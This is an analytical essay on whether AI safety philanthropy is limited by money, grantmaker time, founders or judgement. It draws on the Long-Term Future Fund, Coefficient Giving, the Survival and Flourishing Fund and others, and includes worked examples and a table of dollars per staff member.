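The Long-Term Future Fund documented the 2023 shortage in detail. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those with an average above a threshold. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) puts that threshold at 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 by August. One manager attributed the first rise to changes in funding across the field and the second to worries about the fund's own cash. The fund was now rejecting projects that it had reviewed and would have supported a year earlier, as a funder short of money would be expected to do.

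EA Funds (2023), which ran the fund, estimated that it needed $6.2 million for the next six months and would get about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing a fixed amount and was instead adding two dollars for every dollar donated. That brought expected income to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million.

By September 13, the fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Linch Zhang, one of its managers, thought it was "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months. That was generous, since the fund had $550,000 a month to spend and a target of $1 million a month. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an overview from 2023, put the remaining gap at $450,000 a month. According to EA Funds, the fund had received enough donations by December 21 to use up Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match. At two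 to one, that implies at least $5.25 million in total, so the worst of the shortage lasted only a few months.

The fund also described invented but representative grants it could make with different six-month budgets. With $1 million, it might pay a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning $120,000 for a year's work on interpretability. With $5 million, it might add $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, and $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish. With $7.5 million, it might also give $85,000 to someone whose previous grant had produced no substantial results.

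If these examples are fair, the value of another dollar fell quickly after the first few million. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be.

The fund was short of grantmaking capacity as well as money. One manager wrote that capacity had been low since at least early 2022 and that the number of applications per grantmaker had since grown. The fund also needed a new chair, and the manager expected good candidates to hesitate unless they could count on having enough money to give away. Hazell argues that skilled grantmakers attract donors, but the fund's lack of donors made it harder to recruit a chair.

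### Why an outside dollar might be worth more

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, claims in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

Good Ventures sometimes declines projects that Coefficient considers outstanding, which leaves them open to other donors. A policy group's donors also affect its influence, so a right-of-center group benefits from right-of-center funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

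That last effect is easy to overestimate. Suppose a dollar given to some group does 2 units of good, and a Good Ventures dollar does 1 unit in its next-best use. The group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor does 2 units of good and also lets the group accept another Good Ventures dollar, which does 2 units instead of 1, so the total gain is 3. If the group were only as good as Good Ventures' other options, the match would add nothing. But if the Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have gone unspent because nobody had time to decide where to give it, the total gain this year would be 4.

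A shortage of grantmakers at Coefficient can make outside money look better by comparison. The two-to-five figure is consistent with both a shortage of money across the field and a Good Ventures budget that its advisers struggle to use well. Coefficient published the figure without a calculation, in an appeal to people able to give at least $250,000 a year. Those donors also need someone to find grants for them, and Coefficient was already advising more than 20.

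Coefficient Giving also argued that other funders could correct its mistakes. It admitted it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, had been making grants for this research in the meantime. This is a good argument for having more funders, though they would need to bring their own judgement as well as money.

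Coefficient's remaining argument was that the field was small relative to the risk. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. That comparison is out of date because Coefficient's own AI grantmaking has grown several-fold since then, and it doesn't show what an additional dollar would achieve in either field.

Better evidence that money still matters comes from outside AI. According to EA Funds, in 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. If Good Ventures can send its spare AI money there, that money has a useful alternative, so its shadow price is above zero. Unless Good Ventures budgets for the two causes separately, this fits poorly with Muehlhauser's warning that the money would sit in an account for another year.

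### Work that Good Ventures doesn't fund

More staff at Coefficient would not help a project that Good Ventures has decided not to fund. Benjamin Todd listed several kinds of such projects in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2025). Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, and organizations associated with the rationalist community, including the online forum LessWrong. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States probably lacked full support because they didn't want to appear influenced by an American organization. Most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents reason and choose, fell below the funding bar.

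Some of these limits are legal. Private foundations face restrictions on lobbying grants and can't contribute to political campaigns. Individuals can give to campaigns and to nonprofits that may lobby far more than charities can. One writer on Anthropic's coming wealth argued in 2026 that research charities were "flush with money" while these lobbying groups were still very short of funds. The writer gave no budgets for the groups and was starting an advisory service for donors interested in neglected areas.

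For some work, it matters which funder the money comes from. A European policy institute may benefit greatly from another dollar from a European funder but not at all from another Good Ventures dollar. In a reply under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser acknowledged that money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient's.

One item on Todd's list, though, partly supports the view that grantmaker capacity is the limit. He thought Good Ventures was probably giving too little to technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, partly because it had found it hard to hire grantmakers for that area. FAR AI would experience this as a lack of money, even though it was partly due to understaffing at the funder.

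### Small funds and locked shares in 2026

Small funds handle very little of the field's money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $400 million across 226 public grants, and Manifund's at $6 million across 234. These figures imply an average grant of about $1.8 million for Coefficient and $26,000 for Manifund. One percent of the $1 billion Coefficient expects to spend this year would more than double Manifund's budget.

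Some small funds are still asking for donations. The new Transformative AI Fund, which expects its grants to typically be below $150,000, started with about $1 million and says it could use several times more.

But other small funds have closed for different reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that its managers considered their other work more valuable, and that its unusual grants created legal work and risk for its parent charity. Most of the fund's remaining money is going to Lightcone Commons, a new grant program that expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. The bulletin estimates that the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $3 million in 2025, so early-stage projects may have much more money available than a year ago.

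On its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, Longview Philanthropy announces the end of the fund, which raised money from more than 2,000 donors and granted more than $3.5 million over four years. Longview decided that running the fund well took sustained attention that it would rather give to major donors.

These closures also left some donations waiting. Giving What We Can, which recommends charitable funds to the public, had relied on both closed funds to distribute money for reducing catastrophic risks. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it approached eight potential replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. If that fund passes, it will probably receive a share of the donations that arrive from October. Giving What We Can will hold the rest, or the whole sum if the fund fails, until it finishes more evaluations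 in early 2027. Small donors have supplied this money, and the delay comes from a shortage of vetted grantmakers.

Larger sums are still tied up in company stock. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes, according to the Associated Press. Much of it can't reach charities yet. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, they must schedule sales in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days after making a plan.

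According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* (2026), the largest release of shares, up to 3 billion, comes only when the main lockup ends in the spring of 2027. An organization that runs out of money in January can't pay its staff with a donation that arrives in June. A lender or a foundation with cash could cover the gap, but someone would still have to judge whether the organization was worth saving.

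### Which refusals show a shortage of money

A fund can receive requests for many times its budget and still have enough money, if most of the requests are weak. The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263. The other 615 are weak evidence of a money shortage, because the fund would have refused many of them whatever its budget. Zhang described one common kind of application near the funding bar, in which a student or recent graduate from a leading university wants to do independent research, but the specific proposal isn't very compelling.

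The Long-Term Future Fund's scores are more useful. A project that scored 2.7 in August 2023 would have received a grant in June, and the fund's managers had already reviewed it. Lawrence Chan, who assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them. These judgments are still predictions by people who were raising money for the fund. In 2024, the fund told donors in *The grant decision boundary* that more money would buy projects of similar or slightly lower quality than those near the cutoff. If so, more donations would be useful, but this doesn't show that the fund was missing exceptional projects.

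Hiring freezes at grantees are also hard to interpret. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety wasn't hiring and FAR AI was hiring only one research engineer, which a forum commenter took as a sign of a money shortage. The commenter no longer held that conclusion firmly after others questioned whether the organizations' impact justified more funding.

The limit most plausibly depends on the funder and the size of the grant. Coefficient is mainly short of staff for the grants it can make, although its money still has other good uses. Lobbying groups and some foreign policy institutes probably need money from particular kinds of donors. Small-grant funds can be short of both staff and money, and their position can change within months, as it did in 2023.

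Funders could test whether money is the limit by publishing three figures for each range of grant sizes. The first is the total cost of projects they reviewed, judged to be above a fixed bar, and refused only for lack of money. The second is the total requested in proposals they turned away without a proper review. The third is the cash they have left after subtracting grants already promised. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, had about $1.8 million in the bank in August 2023 but had already promised some of it to grantees. If money is the limit, the first figure should be large and the third close to zero. If staff time is the limit, the second and third should be large.

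The Long-Term Future Fund has shown how to produce the first figure. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs from the top, which showed how much money the fund would need to support every application above a given score. Coefficient could do the same for grants below $500,000 and for grants above $5 million. A funder could also take a sample of the people it narrowly refused and check two years later how many did good work anyway and how many left the field for lack of money.

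## The case that founders and depth of judgement are scarcer

A funder could have plenty of money and enough staff to read every proposal and still find too little worth supporting. Some people think AI safety is approaching this situation because it has too few organizations and too few people willing to start them. Others think the field lacks people who can spot an important idea before it becomes popular, and that more hours of ordinary review won't make up for that lack.

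### Too few organizations

People who worry about a shortage of organizations often start from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of the coming money in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). In May, she valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $220 billion, the pledges of Anthropic's founders at $90 billion and the charitable holdings of Anthropic's employees at $60 billion. If donors spend 10 percent of this $370 billion each year, they will give $37 billion a year. If valuations double and donors spend 15 percent, that rises to $111 billion, which she rounds to about $100 billion. Americans already give some $600 billion a year, so she thought charities as a whole could take in another $50 billion. She was less sure that there were $50 billion worth of projects these donors would find compelling.

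Ransohoff's 10 percent is the least certain number in this calculation. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year during two earlier waves of new wealth, despite public campaigns urging them to give more. That seems to be a share of their total wealth, whereas Ransohoff's rate applies to money already meant for charity, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The same contributor thought the 10 percent might also be far too low.

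The AI companies could also lose much of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked roughly five people how likely an 80 percent fall was within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. If their value did fall that far, organizations founded to use the new money would compete for what was left, as applicants did after FTX collapsed.

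EA Funds used Ransohoff's estimate to argue for its Transformative AI Fund, which it launched in August 2026 as the Long-Term Future Fund closed. The older fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging a little over $40,000. EA Funds argued that the field has many fellowships, courses and research programs for finding and training people, but much less support for starting organizations. Good founders are rare, but the number of people who try depends partly on what they have to give up, and most would have to leave a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and many large funders don't make grants that small.

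EA Funds also wants applicants to bring their own ideas. A funder that decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it can fill only the gaps it has noticed. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for.

This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that grantmakers are less scarce. Small grants take more staff time per dollar, and EA Funds itself wrote that early-stage funding needs many more evaluators. Coefficient Giving thinks many potential founders now work at AI companies, and a small first grant is unlikely to persuade someone to leave a highly paid job there. EA Funds also expects most of its grants to achieve little and an occasional large success to make up for the rest, so it may take years to find out whether small first grants produce good founders.

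Existing organizations can absorb some of the money by growing. Epoch AI, for instance, is roughly tripling its capacity. In politics, growth is a worse substitute for new organizations, because it matters that groups differ from one another. In July, Leicht's *The Flood* described AI safety policy in Washington as a handful of advocacy groups that mostly think alike about tactics. Leicht expected new donors either to give these groups more than they could use well, which would invite a backlash, or to hold their money back.

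Money that AI safety can't use may still do good elsewhere. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and proposes developing vaccines for diseases of the world's poorest people.

The shortage of organizations also has different causes in different countries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes many talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but had almost no way to earn a living from it. Independent groups there have basically no money, and China's rules on philanthropy make them hard to fund even when a donor is willing.

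### Why more hours of review may not help

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund, evidently Caleb Parikh, wrote that he cared more about the field's ability to notice underrated considerations and act on them decisively than about "evaluator hours". He didn't think evaluator hours were the largest bottleneck to distributing billions of dollars well.

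Parikh gave three reasons why full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organizations or doing technical work, so they see little of how it really goes. Few understand any area deeply unless they already have many years of experience in it, which makes it hard to back a promising idea that others overlook or look down on. They also find it hard to change direction quickly, because they have made commitments to the community and have to seek out information that people doing the work come across anyway.

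For these reasons, the fund had relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time running organizations, doing research or working on policy. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of those individuals. When they decided to step back, they closed the fund instead of passing its name to a new team. It had about $3.7 million left to give away.

Parikh acknowledged that grantmaking at the fund's parent charity benefits greatly from dedicated staff, particularly for working through small grants. EA Funds has put more weight on dedicated staff than he did. It gave the new fund a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a second grantmaker, because it believes its Animal Welfare Fund grew mainly after Karolina Sarek began leading it full-time.

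Coefficient's record gives Parikh some support. Coefficient admits it was slow to act on the rising value of technical safety research, which is the kind of failure he expects from full-time grantmakers. But the team was so small in Ajeya Cotra's time that a lack of staff could also explain the delay. Julian Hazell's success with week-long looks at neglected areas counts against Parikh, because it suggests Coefficient's governance team lacked time more than depth.

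Parikh gave no example of an important idea that part-time grantmakers had spotted and full-time ones had missed, so his view rests mainly on his own experience. It still deserves some weight, because he has run a fund for years and, unlike most people who say grantmakers are scarce, he wasn't trying to hire any.

If he is right, a funder should not treat all hours of review as equal. Ten inexperienced recruits could add 15,000 hours a year and clear the queue without finding any important project their colleagues would have missed.

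### Much money, few strong applicants

One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tied the need for grantmakers to the supply of money and applicants. The commenter first asked when a funder would ever say it had enough grantmakers, then considered four cases.

| | Many strong applicants | Few strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Little money** | Grantmakers matter for choosing between applicants, but a few may be enough | Grantmakers should raise money or do direct work |
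| **Much money** | Funders can approve most applicants, though they need some grantmakers to catch harmful projects | Perhaps funders should stop hiring and grantmakers should move into direct work |

The commenter thought AI safety's position was closest to one with much money and few strong applicants. In that situation, an extra reviewer would have little to review, and someone who can judge projects well might be able to run a project. The commenter added that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity, so funders should explain how applicants, money and grantmakers combine to produce results. The commenter was also inclined to spend more on ordinary fieldbuilding instead of active grantmaking.

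Someone who had done a little work incubating projects said that, in their experience, founding one thing yourself usually does more good than getting others to found a couple of things. It is hard to pass on a vision, and people with enough talent are often already doing something equally good.

Muehlhauser agreed that a shortage of founders also limited active grantmaking, but thought more searching could ease it. If a few hundred hours of search reliably produced another good founder, the underlying shortage would be of grantmakers. But if searches stopped producing good candidates after the first few, the shortage of founders would be a separate limit that hiring more people to search would do little to ease.

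The value of creating new projects depends heavily on what their founders give up. At the invented funder with $200 million, the eleventh grantmaker could add 11.25 units of value a year through small grants, or 15 by creating three large projects worth 5 units each. But if each founder leaves work worth 2 units, the three projects add only 9 units. She should then make small grants unless she can create nearly four large projects a year, or about one for every 400 hours of work.

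If good small applicants have run out as well, as the first commenter supposed, the grantmaker has to choose between searching for founders and founding a project herself. Suppose her own project would also be worth 5 units. Two successful searches a year would be worth more, at 6 units, but one would be worth less. If the founders she recruits would otherwise do work worth 4 units, she would need more than five successful searches a year to do better than founding her own project.

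Funders therefore have good reason to look for people who aren't already doing valuable safety work. The founders Muehlhauser's team identified outside its own networks probably gave up less of that work. Coefficient's interest in staff at AI companies is harder to assess, because some of them already work on safety.

### What active grantmaking has produced

In December 2025, Muehlhauser was already advertising for recruiters to headhunt founders and offering $5,000 for a successful referral (*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*). He thought perhaps most activities that would improve how the world handles advanced AI had no significant project behind them. The gaps he listed included tools for detecting dangerous AI behavior in real use, software that makes AI models harder to steal, and ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis.

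He wrote that Coefficient had done active grantmaking several times "to (I think) great success", but again gave no names or count of failures. He listed technology for verifying international agreements on AI as a gap in December and again in May, so five months of searching had not filled that gap to his satisfaction.

The public examples are hard to use as evidence. Jake Mendel's encouragement turned Jason Gross's request for $10,000 into a company, but Gross had approached him first. Coefficient Giving moved quickly to fund Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and reach 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. In its September update, Coefficient did not say whether its staff or Tsimerman proposed the institute, or whether a search for founders led to Resolution, the new alignment research organization.

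Another commenter replied to the four cases by suggesting some successes from other funders, including ProEquip, many of the focused research organizations that Convergent Research has launched, and one case at the research group Forethought. The commenter gave no details of how any of them began, and thought that evidence from the for-profit world might count against active grantmaking. All these examples are projects that were started, so they can't show how many searches failed.

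Coefficient Giving's newest attempt, Project Tailwind, is much more public. The *Project Tailwind* page calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" in AI safety, in the same month that Coefficient named staff time as its own main obstacle. Both can be true, since the first claim is about the whole field and the second is about a single funder. Tailwind combines an open call with talent scouts, a bounty for referrals, direct outreach and pitch days. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization. A few with excellent teams or records could receive more than $200 million. Even the smallest of these grants exceeds the Transformative AI Fund's typical grant, so the two programs mostly serve different stages.

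Staff time also limits Tailwind. Coefficient Giving warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it doesn't expect to answer every submission and may stop accepting them if too many arrive. It automatically filters out proposals that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. It also suggests that some candidates would do better to start a new team inside an existing organization. That would put the money to use without requiring another independent organization, but someone would still have to lead the team.

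Incubators can produce founders without a grantmaker recruiting each one. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot program in London in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven young AI safety organizations, several of which then got their first funding from a network of donors. This early funding doesn't show how many of the eleven went on to do useful work.

Tailwind could give Coefficient the missing data on how often active grantmaking succeeds, provided it tracks everyone its scouts and recruiters approach, including those who say no. It would also need to record the hours spent on each person, what the founders gave up, and whether their organizations were still doing good work two years later. The most useful comparison would be between founders whom staff sought out and founders who answered the open call. If the first group did no better, the extra hours of headhunting would be hard to justify.

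## The case that funders cause the shortage by their own rules

A funder chooses how thoroughly to check a proposal, how many people must approve it and how good it must look. Stricter rules take more staff time, so a strict funder may run out of grantmakers when a more relaxed one would not. Several people complained that Coefficient Giving was causing its own shortage this way in the discussion of Luke Muehlhauser's May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient was loosening some of its rules around the same time, which provides a partial test of their complaint.

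### Five groups that could use $10 million

Scott Alexander joined the discussion on May 17, four days after the post appeared. Muehlhauser's warning about idle money confused him, because he could immediately name five organizations able to absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which test what AI systems can do and how they misbehave; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and the training program MATS. He said he had not really thought the list through, and claimed only that the extra money would do more good than harm by Coefficient's own view of the world.

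Alexander was puzzled by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators, who give money to groups like these because the groups seem good and underfunded. If that works, he argued, Coefficient should be able to do it too. If it is too hard to do well so quickly, the fund is doing harm and should stop, and he wanted to know so that he could stop supporting it.

Muehlhauser replied the next day without discussing individual groups. The four reasons he gave for such gaps call for different remedies.

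| Why a good group still has a gap | What could close it |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of funders, and other funders' money is scarcer than Coefficient's | Money from other donors |
| It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar | A lower bar |
| Coefficient funded it recently and can't check every new claim about what it could spend | Lighter checks on known groups, or more staff |
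| Its renewal or expansion is waiting for an investigator | Lighter checks on known groups, or more staff |

He added that a group might have just won a large grant that outsiders hadn't heard about. Julia Wise pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not on the scale he had in mind.

Alexander's test, whether the money would do more good than harm, is easier to pass than Coefficient's. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its causes. If so, $10 million that would do only a little good at one of the five groups would do more elsewhere, and Coefficient is right to leave that gap unfilled.

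His complaint is stronger where a group is waiting for a new grant or a renewal. Coefficient already knows these groups, so a short conversation and a look at the budget may often be enough. It can also investigate them less often by making longer grants. A three-year grant like Epoch AI's takes one investigation, while renewing every year would take three.

A commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. The fund could then support groups that were only stuck in Coefficient's queue and look more closely at those Coefficient had doubts about. Sharing the reasons would take some staff time, but much less than a second investigation.

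### How part-time evaluators work so quickly

Part-time evaluators save time partly by checking applications less thoroughly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, described the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process as "highly time constrained". He worked well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He warned readers considering a substantial donation to do their own research.

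Muehlhauser had doubts about the results. He didn't know many of the fund's latest grantees. Of those he did know, he was happy to fund many generously, but he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some. He wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same decisions. He gave no examples or numbers, so it is hard to tell how many bad grants he had in mind.

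This suggests a way out of Alexander's dilemma. Quick evaluators can do a lot of good overall while making some grants that a better-informed funder would refuse. Coefficient could think those mistakes would do it too much damage if it made them itself, and still be glad that the fund exists.

The two funders also spend time on different work. Muehlhauser wanted new staff mainly for active grantmaking and for strategy in areas such as information security and AI character (roughly, the values and dispositions of AI models). An evaluator who chooses well among applicants in a month or two may be little help with that strategy work.

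But Coefficient chose this emphasis. Berger acknowledged in March that creating new grantees takes time grantmakers could spend giving more to existing ones, but he thought it could lead to larger organizations later. He wrote that many of Coefficient's best grants had come only after staff recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organization.

He may well be right. But a funder that only answered applications would need fewer grantmakers, so an established group in the queue is waiting partly because Coefficient has decided that its grantmakers' time is better spent on other work.

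### Spending less time on each grant

Marcus Abramovitch also doubted the shortage, because he expected grantmakers to be able to handle many more organizations than they had. He guessed that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. At ten people per organization, each grantmaker would look after about three organizations. He thought the load would be lighter still because renewals should need little review and many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants.

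A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was better to compare grantmakers with everyone who could work in the field if funded. cb said that some renewals were already very quick, but that grantmakers spent longer on others because they helped grantees hire, revise their plans or expand into new areas. One colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing security problems, and Heron then started new programs to address them.

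Abramovitch's figures are too rough to show that there are enough grantmakers, but the reply shows that Coefficient's staff spend part of their time on help that a funder could leave to others.

On May 25, a commenter, Buhl, asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of investigation instead of hiring. Buhl, an outsider, had the impression that Coefficient was short of grantmakers because they spent so long forming their own detailed views about each grant. Julian Hazell replied in June that funders were already investigating less rigorously, but acknowledged that this didn't fully answer the question.

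Suppose ten grantmakers have 15,000 hours a year between them and spend 60 hours on each grant, so they can make 250 grants. If they cut the time to 40 hours, they can make 375, the same gain as hiring five more people. When money is plentiful and there are enough similar proposals, the change is worthwhile as long as the average value of a grant falls by less than a third.

If money is also scarce, a smaller drop in grant quality is enough to cancel the benefit of making more grants. Say each grant produces 3 units of value and uses money that would produce 1 unit elsewhere, for a net gain of 2. Making 50 percent more grants helps only if the average net gain stays above 1.33, so the average value must stay above 2.33, which is about 22 percent below the original 3. Nobody has published figures showing how much the value of AI safety grants falls when grantmakers spend less time on them.

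Another commenter proposed setting a bar and choosing at random among the projects above it. This would save the time spent comparing good proposals, but a grantmaker would still have to judge which projects cleared the bar and which might do harm.

Harmful grants are the main reason for caution. Ebenezer Dukakis thought Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight, which suggested AI grantmaking needed care. But he wanted Coefficient to reflect publicly on what had gone wrong, and he doubted attracting more talent would fix it. The grant is weak evidence that investigations should be longer, because more checking might not have revealed how OpenAI would develop.

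Some of the rules come from outside the grantmaking team. Another participant, Jay K, noted that donors may limit overhead costs or restrict what their money can support. Legal risk and administrative costs grow roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size, and payments to individuals or across borders can add hidden costs. Investigating grants less would save little of this legal and administrative work.

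A funder's rule can also result from the shortage. On its *Grantmaking* page, the research nonprofit FAR AI said it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had limited capacity to evaluate applications. It had $12 million from Coefficient and planned to launch public calls soon. More evaluators might have removed this barrier, which would have looked arbitrary to a researcher who knew no such expert. Coefficient's closed call for AI governance proposals is a similar case.

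### What happened when Coefficient loosened its rules

Coefficient Giving first changed its approval process for a 2025 call for technical AI safety research. It says that by March 2026 other teams were considering a similar change.

The technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025 and more than tripled its total, but its headcount also roughly tripled, so the new process probably explains only part of the increase. The team may still have found it hard to keep up that pace while training so many new people.

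Coefficient Giving made wider changes in 2026. That spring, George Rosenfeld, the deputy director of its work on catastrophic risks, and his colleague Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking. In Coefficient's September update, its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that investigations were now shorter, partly so that each grantmaker could complete more of them. Coefficient had also moved decisions closer to the grantmakers who knew the most about a project, so one sign-off besides the investigator's is now usually enough. It had removed other steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar for funding.

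Her example of the new speed was the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, approved in 12 days. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity*, a 2026 call, gave one to two months as the expected time for a full investigation after an applicant passed the first stage. Tsimerman was an unusually easy case, since few applicants have a Fields Medal, and Oehlsen presumably chose a fast grant to make her point. The 12 days also include waiting time, and a grant can be approved faster just by spending less time in someone's inbox, even if the investigator works on it for as many hours as before.

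A better test would compare grants and staff before and after the changes, but Coefficient has not published the figures needed. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient has 70 full-time equivalent staff working on AI safety, but there is no matching figure for 2025. If grants grow from $400 million to $1 billion and the amount per person stays the same, Coefficient would have had 28 of these staff in 2025 and added 42 since.

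That seems unlikely. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across the whole organization, including its work on global health and farm animals, and Muehlhauser wrote that it routinely hired fewer people than it aimed to. If it had 50 AI safety staff in 2025, for example, the amount per person rose from $8 million to about $14 million, an increase of nearly 80 percent.

Larger grants explain some of that increase. The new grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI add up to almost $300 million, close to 30 percent of the expected total for the year. Oehlsen did not say how many grants Coefficient had made in 2026, so it isn't clear whether each grantmaker is completing more investigations or mainly approving larger sums.

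Expectations also rose quickly. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating new organizations. By May, Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures alone to give around $1 billion for AI. The spring project may have helped, but two months is a short time for a new process to make that much difference. Good Ventures was already eager to give faster, and a greater willingness to make very large grants probably mattered too.

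So a funder can move much more money per grantmaker within a year. It is too early to tell whether the faster grants are as good, since many of the projects have barely started.

Coefficient's rules were probably only part of the cause of the shortage, which continued after it loosened them. Oehlsen wrote that the changes let each grantmaker do much more, but that this alone wouldn't keep pace with Coefficient's plans. She still named staff time as the main obstacle and was "hiring aggressively". However, Coefficient was raising its ambitions at the same time, and a funder that does so whenever it gains capacity may always feel short of staff. Berger also wrote that he wanted to keep Coefficient's "relatively light staffing ratio" as it grew, so some of the strain is deliberate. Reopening the call for AI governance proposals without cutting back on active grantmaking would be good evidence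 that the shortage had eased.

Alexander sounded less worried by September. He wrote, in suggesting ways for Astral Codex Ten readers to help with AI safety, that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered", and that small donors were most clearly needed at partisan organizations and political candidates who can't accept some institutional money. He did not mention his five groups again, so he may have learned that they already had grants, or Coefficient may have reached them in its queue.

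## How many grants and dollars each grantmaker handles, compared with NIH, NSF and large foundations

Coefficient Giving almost certainly directs more money per person than it did a year ago, and it still says it is short of staff. Comparing its grantmakers' workload with that of grantmakers elsewhere helps show whether it is unusual.

The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists each funder's expected giving and its AI safety staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time people count as one. The smaller funders it lists include Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work; and the GTR fund, which distributes money from the German investor Jan Beckers.

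| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Grants, 2025 | Staff (FTE) | Dollars per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 232 | 75 | $13 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 0 | 3 | $83 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | – | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | – | 11 | $9 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | – | 12 | $8 million |
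| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 88 | 10 | $6 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 0 | 2 | $23 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | – | 1 | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 27 | 2 | $10 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | about 0 | 1 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | – | 2 | $5 million |
| Manifund | $8 million | 144 | 2 | $4 million |
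| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | 20 | 1 | $4 million |

Together these funders expect to give about $1.85 billion with 140 staff, or $13 million each.

### Why these figures are rough

Longview's estimated dollars per staff member fell by more than half in a few months, mostly because the estimates changed. The July edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* doubled the six-month growth in a total on Longview's website to get about $350 million for the year, or $27 million for each of 13 staff. The November edition used a $200 million target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and counted 18 staff, which gives about $11 million each.

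The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ratio rose from roughly $4 million to $6 million for a better reason. The fund recommended $63 million in its main round, well above the advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

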